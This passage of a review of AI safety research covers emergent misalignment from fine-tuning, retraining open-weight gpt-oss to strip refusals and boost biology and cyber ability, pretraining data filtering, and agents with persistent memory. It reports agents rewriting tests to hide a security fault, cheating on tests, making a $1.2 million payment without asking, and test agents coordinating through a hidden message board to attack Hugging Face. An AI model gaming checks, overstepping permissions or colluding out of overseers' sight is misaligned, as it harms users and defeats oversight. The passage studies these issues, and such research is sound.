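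Presenting the same training content as code instead of advice reduced the misalignment rate by about half on average. The internal direction associated with misalignment also differed between some models. When Li and colleagues took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

Betley's group had seen something similar with number sequences that GPT-4o had generated under an instruction to be evil. They removed the instruction and trained models on the numbers alone. These models gave the most misaligned answers when the questions had the same format as the training data.

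These results are evidence against a complete change of character. Li and colleagues found that when a prompt tells a model to play an evil character, its behavior does not depend on distance from any training data. But the results are compatible with a weaker version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning makes certain characters easier to bring out, especially in situations like those in training.

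Even the affected models don't misbehave consistently. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave an acceptable or incoherent answer four times out of five on questions chosen to show the effect. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight open models trained on 13 datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that the rates usually reported depend on the few questions asked, the choice of judge and the cut-off scores, and can include failures caused by a loss of ability.

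Low rates of misalignment are especially hard to interpret because harmless data can produce them too. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on odd but harmless tastes, and 4.5% after training on scatological preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment than the highest-rated, but even the highest-rated caused some. A rate of 5% therefore does not show that a model has learned malice from its data. The 50% rate in GPT-4.1 would be much harder to explain this way, since training on secure code produced almost no misalignment.

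### Retraining a misaligned model

Early results suggested that the effect was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, although it left the model more likely to write insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour became less common but did not return to their original level.

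In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found an even faster recovery. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and risky advice could make the model misaligned again, so the apparent resistance had come from the difference in length. The experiment shows that a quick recovery can be misleading, but it tested only one fairly small model, so it does not overturn the GPT-4o result.

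A more serious problem is that retraining may only hide the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues retrained misaligned copies of GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The misalignment almost disappeared on plain questions. But when told to answer as a Python string, as in the insecure-code data, the retrained models still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, while the original model gave none.

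The hidden effect was far larger when a single round of training mixed good and bad examples. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time to plain questions, but 22.3% of the time to questions with the Python instruction. The model can learn when to behave badly from the contrast in mixed data, which the original 6,000 examples lacked. Another experiment mixed poisonous fish recipes with safe recipes for other dishes. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

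Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that requests or permits the bad behaviour. Because the instruction accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change what it does by default. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used this method in training its production models. In their tests, it usually helped with plain questions, but other instructions could bring the misalignment back, even harmless ones such as telling the model to seek the truth. Less misalignment remained when GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method. Repeating the exact training instruction then led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from another model. The other instructions they tried had no effect on the model trained on its own answers.

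### Drift back towards pretraining

All of this suggests that training a model to behave well leaves only a shallow mark. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed a general reason, which they call elasticity. They treat a model as a way of compressing all its training data with a limited number of parameters. When new training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

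Δ₂ / Δ₁ ≈ |D₁| / |D₂|

D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the much smaller set used to teach good behaviour, and each Δ is the model's loss of fit to the corresponding dataset. If D₁ is 10,000 times larger than D₂, the model's fit to D₂ worsens about 10,000 times as much as its fit to D₁. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one does most of the stretching.

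The researchers tested the idea on open models with up to 13 billion parameters. In all 27 comparisons, a model had a lower training error when learning to imitate an earlier version of itself than a later one. Some of the differences were tiny, and the lower error could be partly because the earlier version's text was easier to predict. In a second experiment, models trained on a larger number of safe conversations were safer at first, but their safety declined faster when they were then trained on unsafe ones. The decline later levelled off. Both the rapid early decline and the levelling-off were stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

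Elasticity would help explain why a few thousand examples can outweigh a developer's safety training. Elasticity alone does not explain emergent misalignment, because training on secure code also disturbs the model but causes almost no misalignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) may partly explain this difference, since it reports that some training examples trigger the drift much more than others. But insecure code also made a base model malicious, which drift alone should not do, because a base model has no safety training to lose.

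### Examples in the context

If a few thousand training examples can bring out a malicious character, a few examples in a prompt might do the same without changing the weights. The first study tested this with insecure code and found no effect, as a referee noted in the *Peer Review File*. Afonin and colleagues later reported that examples in a prompt can have this effect, and *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigated when they do.

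In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro received eight pieces of harmful advice on finance or extreme sports, then answered unrelated questions. Less than 1% of its answers were misaligned when the advice appeared as documents to consult. The rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the same words appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, in a pattern for the model to continue. Adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate for the financial documents to 68%, so the documents were harmless only while the model treated them as information.

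Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap with the financial advice, about 11 points, and several other recent models showed none. The difference from the first study may therefore come from the models, which were more than a year apart, or from the use of advice instead of code. Li and colleagues also found advice more effective than code in fine-tuning. An agent that treats its own earlier mistakes as a pattern to follow could get worse within a single long session.

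### Testing for a change in propensity

A developer who fine-tunes a model for programming will naturally test it on programming. Such a test would have revealed the insecure code in Betley's models, but not the advice about hitmen. Standard safety tests can also miss this broader change. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of it on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, because the misaligned models mainly gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

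Tests of dangerous knowledge would not detect emergent misalignment either. Betley and colleagues told the referees that their models had not noticeably lost ability or knowledge and were using their existing abilities and knowledge to do harm. For example, the original GPT-4o knew what a hitman was but did not recommend hiring one. The models' propensities had changed, and an assessor can see this only by asking about subjects far from the training task.

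Dubiński's results mean that the assessor also needs to see the training data, or at least know what it looked like, to include its cues in the questions. Even with the right cue, an assessor who collects 100 answers has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no misaligned ones if 0.41% of answers are misaligned. Checking the data is not reliable either, since OpenAI's filters for customers' fine-tuning data did not flag the original study's datasets as malicious.

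In 2025, OpenAI's researchers used a wider test, with 44 questions on subjects such as health, dangerous activities and seeking power, and further questions to separate kinds of bad behaviour. They proposed using the model's internal features as an early warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model passed the main misalignment test too, but in other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

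Outside assessors rarely have the access that this method requires. Wang and colleagues also knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and they acknowledge that finding an unknown kind would be harder.

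## gpt-oss: a release assessment that retrained the model first

Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further, and the developer cannot control the result. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 117 billion parameters. Before the release, its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in the parts of biology and cybersecurity that matter most for misuse, then assessed the retrained versions.

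### Why testing the released version is not enough

A company that keeps a model's weights private can filter the model's answers, block abusive customers or withdraw the model. Once it releases the weights, it can't do any of this to copies on other people's computers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the models to stop refusing harmful requests, or to be better at causing harm, and that OpenAI could not then revoke their access.

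Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated possible harm from how frequently the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticise this practice because it covers only the model as released. Further training can change a model's propensity to refuse unsafe requests, which is what a refusal rate measures.

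Most people who misuse an open model would not have to retrain it, because one capable team can remove its safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They recommend judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of its weights. They also think danger thresholds should be set at a lower measured capability for open models than for closed ones. Attackers may use an open model to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

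### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI first specified who might do the retraining. Their attacker understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing. But this attacker can't build a comparable model from scratch, since someone who could would have little need for gpt-oss.

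The retraining aimed to make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse and to make it more skilled in either biology or cybersecurity. For biology, the researchers used reinforcement learning with a web browser and specialist material. For cybersecurity, they had the model practise on security puzzles. They skipped AI self-improvement, the third risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (its policy on severe harms), because the model was far from the threshold and modest extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

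Under the framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The researchers couldn't safely test this directly, so they mostly used harmless questions about laboratory work that require similar knowledge. They compared the retrained model with human experts, with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse, and with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High.

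### What the retrained models could do

The retrained biology model beat the expert baseline on one of the four main tests and o3 on another, by a single point.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | about 20% | above | below | no clear difference |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | below | one point above | about level with Kimi K2 |
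| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | 54% | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | below | below | clearly above |

The retrained model did about as well as o3 on average on four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. OpenAI reports that SecureBio still found the model less reliable and less thorough than o3 in a wider assessment, which included probing it by hand.

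In cybersecurity, the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles. The researchers also gave the models five simulated computer networks to attack. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss succeeded on any of them without hints.

An attacker can also try the same thing many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated how much this would help on the professional puzzles with a variant of the pass@k formula:

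pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

As before, p is the chance of success on one attempt and k is the number of attempts. The new term, α, accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be worth only ten independent ones. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would probably attract attention long before reaching that number.

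### Fewer refusals or greater ability?

In biology, retraining raised scores most on the questions that require long written answers. The released model scored zero on these because it refused to answer, and the retrained model scored above the expert baseline. Much of that rise therefore reflects a change in the model's propensity to refuse.

The released model rarely refused on the other three tests, so removing refusals can't explain any improvement there. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall gain in biology to fewer refusals and to web browsing. Browsing adds information to the model's context, not its weights, so only a smaller part of the gain can reflect greater skill in biology. Early versions had been furthest behind the experts at finding errors in lab procedures. The researchers created training material specifically for this skill, but the model still fell short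 of the experts.

The cybersecurity tests measure added ability more cleanly, because the released model never refused them and browsing hardly helped. The gain from retraining was within the margin of error. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. It had already been through extensive reinforcement learning as an agent, so further training of this kind may have had little left to improve.

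### The decision to release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the retrained model had not reached High capability in either field. The company also concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release the weights, though they accept that the release may have added a small amount of biological capability.

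The first conclusion relies on the retrained model being below o3 overall and on o3 being below High. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI under a nondisclosure agreement, describes o3 as close to the threshold, because it had beaten the experts on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA. OpenAI had also begun to treat ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, as High in biology as a precaution. The conclusion therefore depended heavily on ProtocolQA. One outside recommendation was to drop this test from the thresholds because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, arguing that no other test gave the same signal.

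Outsiders also can't check how far below the High threshold the model was. When METR asked for clear criteria for High, OpenAI answered that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. OpenAI was more receptive to advice about the experiments, and METR counted five of its six most urgent recommendations as implemented.

The second conclusion depended partly on timing, because the same release would have looked like a bigger step a few weeks earlier. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the retrained gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher on SecureBio's tests, even when DeepSeek's model could browse the web. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found that they roughly matched the retrained gpt-oss on the biology tests.

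OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same retraining. They might well have scored higher with it, so the comparison probably exaggerates the lead of gpt-oss, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. But OpenAI also did not measure how dangerous the existing open models could already become. The test scores also don't reflect how easy each model is to run. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single high-end graphics processor, whereas DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger and need much more hardware.

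Comparing each model with what is already available can also let risk build up gradually. If every new open model is allowed to beat the best existing one by two points on some test, ten releases can raise the best score by 20 points without any of them looking significant. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

### How high the ceiling really is

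Developers have an incentive to do this kind of test poorly, because the less skilfully they retrain a model, the safer it appears. OpenAI used its best reinforcement learning methods, which makes its result more credible. But Wallace and colleagues note that their retraining may still have fallen short, because their specialist datasets were small, the software around the model was simple, and they did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the pretraining data.

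An attacker might also have more money than OpenAI assumed, or get help from someone who does. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's assumptions excluded that case, as well as ordinary customers whose training accidentally makes a model behave badly, as in emergent misalignment.

The estimate will also go out of date. The released weights of gpt-oss will stay the same, but people will find better ways to train and use them. Many of gpt-oss's failures in cybersecurity came from poor planning and a lack of persistence, so a better harness might help it, just as a better harness helped GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

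Frontier models have become much more capable since o3. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Attackers might be able to train older open models on the output of models like Astra, a possibility OpenAI could not have tested in 2025.

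This matters less for gpt-oss itself because other open models have overtaken it. It scored 19% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. In July 2026, Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) listed scores of 46% for its own open model, Inkling, and 54.7% for Z.AI's GLM 5.2. The test conditions may differ, but an attacker today would have better models to start from. The problem of ageing estimates also applies to those models, and it becomes more serious as they get closer to the frontier.

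### Retraining tests in 2026

Thinking Machines repeated part of OpenAI's test before releasing Inkling. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), the company says it trained versions of Inkling and a smaller model to comply with harmful requests, an approach it credits to OpenAI. It found that these versions gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open models already give.

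This test is narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing refusals but not training the models to become better at biology or hacking, so its result is closer to a measure of Inkling's existing knowledge than to a worst case. The model card also gives no scores for the retrained versions, which makes the conclusion hard to check. However, four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release.

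Z.AI has endorsed the idea in principle. Its November 2026 framework, written with Concordia AI, calls testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing a frontier model's weights. Tse and colleagues also describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and Z.AI released the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but it can't replace a retraining test, because the final stage still makes the weights available to anyone.

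These two companies show that the method is still in use, though not how common it is among the many others that publish weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

A developer can also try to limit what retraining can bring out. Most attempts add a defence to a finished model. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six such defences on four open models and found that researchers had usually tried them only against a fixed amount of harmful training. When the harmful training continued longer, the model ended up more harmful than at release in all 72 runs. The defences often delayed or disrupted the attack, but attackers who have the weights can keep training.

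Filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep the model from ever reading dangerous material, so that an attacker has to teach it something new. That should take more data and computing than recovering an ability that a later defence has suppressed, since the ability may remain latent in the weights, as in the password-locked models.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The strictest version removed all of them. A gentler version, used only in the last phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. This reduced the share removed in that phase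 from 9.4% to about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The filtered models knew much less about the targeted topics and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a format that hid the other options, and in that format the filtered models did no better than chance.

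The filtered models also resisted retraining well. After 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, they still contained less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model. Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Ordinary training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the main alternative defence.

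However, that attack used only two graphics processors for about 17 hours, which would cost roughly $100 at typical rental prices. OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend at least 10,000 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues show that filtering raises the cost of restoring the knowledge, but they don't show by how much for an attacker with that budget.

OpenAI had less success with a milder measure, roughly halving the amount of some kinds of biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction. But halving is much weaker than removal, since a fact that appears in 40 documents will still appear in about 20. On the positive side, Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not quickly gain much by training the model on extra biology text.

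Filtering may also work less well on stronger models. Thinking Machines considers it promising, especially in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model is unlikely to deduce. But the company warns that a capable enough model might deduce what the filter removed. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too small to show whether this would happen.

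The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. Circuit breaking, a later stage of training that disrupts how a model processes harmful material, largely prevented this, and the two methods complemented each other. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

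The researchers note that a person who can easily find such a text could also read it without a model, so the model's help may be limited. A capable model could help more, by explaining a paper that its user doesn't understand or combining several into a plan. A filtered model therefore needs testing after retraining, with the missing documents in its context, and under both conditions at once.

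## Agents that keep memories between sessions

Text in a model's context normally disappears when the session ends. Many agents now save some of it in notes or files, which the software around the model puts back into the context in the next session. The weights stay the same, but the agent may behave quite differently after a few weeks of use, often because of text it wrote itself.

### How notes change an agent

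As these agents work, they write notes on things that may be useful later, such as a user's preference or a procedure. A file of instructions for one kind of task is usually called a skill. In a later session, the software either loads the whole file or searches a larger store for entries related to the task. The model reads the retrieved notes along with the new request, acts, and may then revise the notes. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a frozen model whose answer depends on the new request and the retrieved text, so past experience can affect the answer only through that text.

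Suppose a coding agent works on the same project in three sessions. In the first, an automated test fails. The agent finds that the test expects an old version number, while the locked code from an outside supplier has a newer one. It corrects the test and saves a note that the supplier's code is locked, so an outdated test needs updating. In the second session, another test fails for the same reason. The agent reads its note and fixes the test with little investigation. It then shortens the note to "if a test fails, update the test". In the third session, the failing test is right. The locked code has a fault that lets unknown users delete things as if they were administrators. The agent follows its note and rewrites the test to expect this, so the test passes and the fault is hidden.

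The third session resembles a real result. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), five Claude models wrote notes during ten legitimate repairs of outdated tests and were then given this permission fault. The models hid the fault in 33 of 60 attempts with their notes and in none of 15 attempts without them.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, counts a change as self-improvement only if the agent keeps it, reuses it and performs better as a result. The second session in the example meets that test. In the third, the agent reuses the same note in the same way, but this time doing so causes damage.

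### Skills and tools that agents write for themselves

*From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can write itself useful skills from an unfamiliar document. It uses CL-bench, the benchmark of invented legal systems, manuals and similar material. In the paper's method, Ctx2Skill, one copy of a model reads the document and sets five practice tasks with marking criteria. A second copy attempts them using a skill file, and a judge marks each answer. Further copies work out what knowledge the failed answers lacked and add it to the file. They also revise the first copy's instructions when its tasks are too easy. After five rounds, the model attempts the benchmark's own tasks with both the document and a finished skill file in its context.

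| Model | Document only | Skills written in one pass | Ctx2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 22.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 19.1% | 21.4% |

More practice did not keep helping. GPT-4.1 scored 15.9% with the skills from the first round and 14.7% with those from the fifth. The practice tasks had become increasingly strange, and the file had filled up with advice for dealing with them. Si and colleagues therefore saved the hardest failure and the easiest success from each round, retested every version of the file on these, and kept the version with the highest value of

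(hard tasks solved + 1) / (hard tasks + 1) × (easy tasks solved + 1) / (easy tasks + 1)

With five tasks of each kind, a file that solves all the hard ones but only two easy ones scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A file that solves three hard and four easy ones scores higher, at 0.67 × 0.83, or about 0.56. Adding the fractions would have produced a tie, but multiplying them penalises a file that improves on hard tasks by getting worse at easy ones.

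Most of this improvement looks like elicitation. The document was already in the context, and the same model derived the skills by reading it, so the file mainly helped the model use information it already had. GPT-5.1 marked both the practice tasks and the benchmark, so some of the gain may also come from learning which answers GPT-5.1 scores highly.

Other agents rewrite the software that runs them. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), a frozen model can change its standing instructions, its tools and the rest of its harness, while a fixed outer layer calls the model, carries out its commands and records each run. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises results for an earlier system of this kind, SICA, by Robeyns and colleagues. Over 15 rounds of editing its own code, SICA went from solving 17% to 53% of 50 problems from SWE-bench,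 a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. Its additions included a better text editor and tools for finding definitions in large codebases. The set of problems is small, and if the same ones guided the editing, part of the gain may not carry over to others. But the size of the gain fits the ARC-AGI-3 results, where the same model also performed far better with a better harness.

When a note records something the model could not have known, the resulting ability depends on both the model and the file that holds the note, so deleting the file removes the ability.

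Memory can also make an agent perform worse. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A model acting as judge traced 52% of them to a stored item that the agent had followed. Most often the item was wrong, but in other cases the agent misused a correct item or applied it where it did not belong. The remaining failures had no visible link to memory, and some may have been due to chance, since an agent that succeeds three times can still fail on another attempt.

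### Fewer refusals after ordinary work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran one of the first systematic tests of whether memory also affects safety. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, spend three rounds on SWE-bench problems and save the strategies it found useful. Then they asked it for harmful programs. Access to the saved strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests that produced the harmful result from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded in about a quarter of cases.

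The strategies came from ordinary bug-fixing. This comparison can't show whether their content mattered or whether any long block of coding advice would have led the model to treat each request as a task to complete.

A second experiment used 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a record of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one case, the records linked reassurance with good ratings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all put past ratings ahead of the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the records, no model did so. Because the researchers wrote a misleading pattern into the records, these rates show how easily a model follows one. They don't measure how often such patterns would arise in practice.

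A pattern also arose by itself in a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B. The agent's behaviour on ten test requests was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, so an assessor who stopped at round 50 would have seen no warning. Shortly before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it had begun to associate refunds with good ratings.

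### Notes that outgrow their purpose

Liang and colleagues tested newer models and let them write their own notes. A user asked for a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and when the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied that it didn't need to keep asking. The agent finished the job and wrote a note. In a new session, it received a task with much higher stakes, and investigating would reveal a reason to check with the user first. Its standing instructions told it to be careful with risky or irreversible actions. In one example, an agent sent a simulated $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

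The table compares this experiment, which used everyday tasks, with the one in which correct tests exposed broken safeguards. "Transcript" means the agent received a record of the earlier session instead of its own note.

| Model | Acted without asking: no memory | Transcript | Own note | Hid a broken safeguard: no memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | <1% | 34% | 79% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
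| Claude Opus 4.7 | <1% | 23% | 58% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Fable 5, the strongest of these models, was barely affected, although in the second test a safety filter ended 39% of the sessions in which it had notes, and these sessions counted as not hiding the fault. The trend towards safety is not consistent, however. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can only pass by cheating, notes from legitimate repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Sonnet 4.6's by only 4 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid broken safeguards 96% of the time with its notes, compared with 36% without them.

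Notes usually did more harm than transcripts, which points to a problem in the writing. Let c₀ be the situation in which the user gave permission. A full note records "act without asking, in c₀", while a shortened one records only "act without asking". If acting unchecked is harmful everywhere else, an agent that follows its note exactly goes from never doing harm to doing it with probability

P(x ≠ c₀)

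which is the share of its tasks that fall outside the original situation. If nine-tenths of its work is routine clean-up, one task in ten now goes wrong. Of 599 notes that the researchers rated, 93% were broader than what the user had said. But transcripts, which leave nothing out, also led to some unsafe actions, so the models overgeneralise when they read as well.

Some of the results can fairly be explained by the agent doing what it thinks the user wants, without any change in its propensities. This explanation fits less well for tasks where the agent could run a safety check by itself without bothering anyone. Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check in 66% of the coding tasks of this kind, although the user had never asked it to skip checks.

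Stored text can shift an agent's judgement too. Sonnet 4.6 kept notes after a user described a painful event and asked for kindness. With those notes, it preferred the weaker of two poems 55% of the time when told that the user had written it, up from 21%. Notes from conversations with users who had suffered from uncritical feedback led Opus 4.7 to report flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. *PersistBench* (2026), which supplies the memories instead of letting the model write them, reports a median failure rate of 97.8% on tasks where a user's stored beliefs conflict with an objective answer.

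### As the store grows

When an agent with memory behaves worse over time, its memory may not be the cause. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an assistant with memory on 1,867 emails from one mailbox at the energy company Enron. Violations such as leaking private information accumulated over time, but they also accumulated for an assistant without memory, because the emails became more sensitive.

The researchers therefore saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if it could be traced to the memory and the same model behaved safely without the memory. In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% for designs that search the whole store and for some that summarise it. It stayed at 10% to 20% for a design that keeps only recent text.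 Everyday rates would be lower, because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot. The rate also rose with randomly chosen requests.

Summaries can introduce errors that were not in the original texts. In one case, two emails set severance pay at £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. The memory system condensed them into a range for European staff, and the assistant then promised £20,000 to a third employee.

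Many of these failures don't involve a change of propensity. An assistant that reveals one patient's treatment to another may be no more careless than before but have more to reveal. A further experiment, on OpenClaw and a similar platform for agents that work on a user's own computer, comes closer to showing a change. Each agent had a saved note describing a workflow that could expose passwords, and the researchers varied only the amount of harmless, unrelated text stored with it. The agents exposed more passwords when more text was stored, in all seven combinations of model and platform, and none pointed out the danger. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on the other, though with only 20 tasks these percentages represent few cases.

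### Three ways that goals might change

All these experiments measure behaviour while the stored text is in the context. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on continual learning for LLM agents, argues that an agent's goals and values could also change during deployment, in three ways.

The first is learning from poorly chosen experience. A developer can select training data to avoid bad lessons, but nobody selects what an agent encounters while it works. The series compares this to people paid by the hour, who can become less honest about how they spend their time. Researchers have observed agents picking up bad habits, as with the agent that learned to give refunds and the ones that learned to rewrite tests. It remains a conjecture that such habits would become goals that the agent pursues in unrelated situations.

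The second route is reflection. Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader value, as some people move from ordinary moral intuitions to utilitarianism. An agent might begin to reflect because being helpful conflicts with being harmless, because human preferences are unclear in a new situation, or because its developer encourages it. Anthropic, for instance, says in its constitution for Claude that it hopes the model will examine its values and endorse them. Until recently, a model lost its conclusions when the chat ended, but a model with memory can save them and build on them.

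This route is conjecture, and the series acknowledges that other researchers disagree. The objection is that an agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The reply is that planning often means dropping subgoals that no longer make sense, so the agent already practises questioning goals and might come to question its main ones. The nearest evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who found that when a user asked an agent to prioritise speed on one task, Claude models recorded this as a standing goal in 77% to 99% of their notes, depending on the model. However, this was careless note-taking and involved no reflection on values.

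The third route is spread between instances, which are separately running copies of a model. Several coding agents may already share one file of instructions, and future agents may share a large memory. Alex Mallen argues that the values most likely to spread this way are those that favour long-term influence, because an agent that holds them has a reason to pass them on. Chatbot personas have spread in a similar but indirect way, by persuading users to paste text that recreates the personas into other chats. Behaviour has also spread directly through shared text, on a large scale.

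In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some of them found that they could leave text for one another in a shared software store, which became an unsanctioned message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the test was scored. Agents took on tasks and goals from one another's messages, and many joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this kind of communication often began when an agent left a note for itself to use later and others found it.

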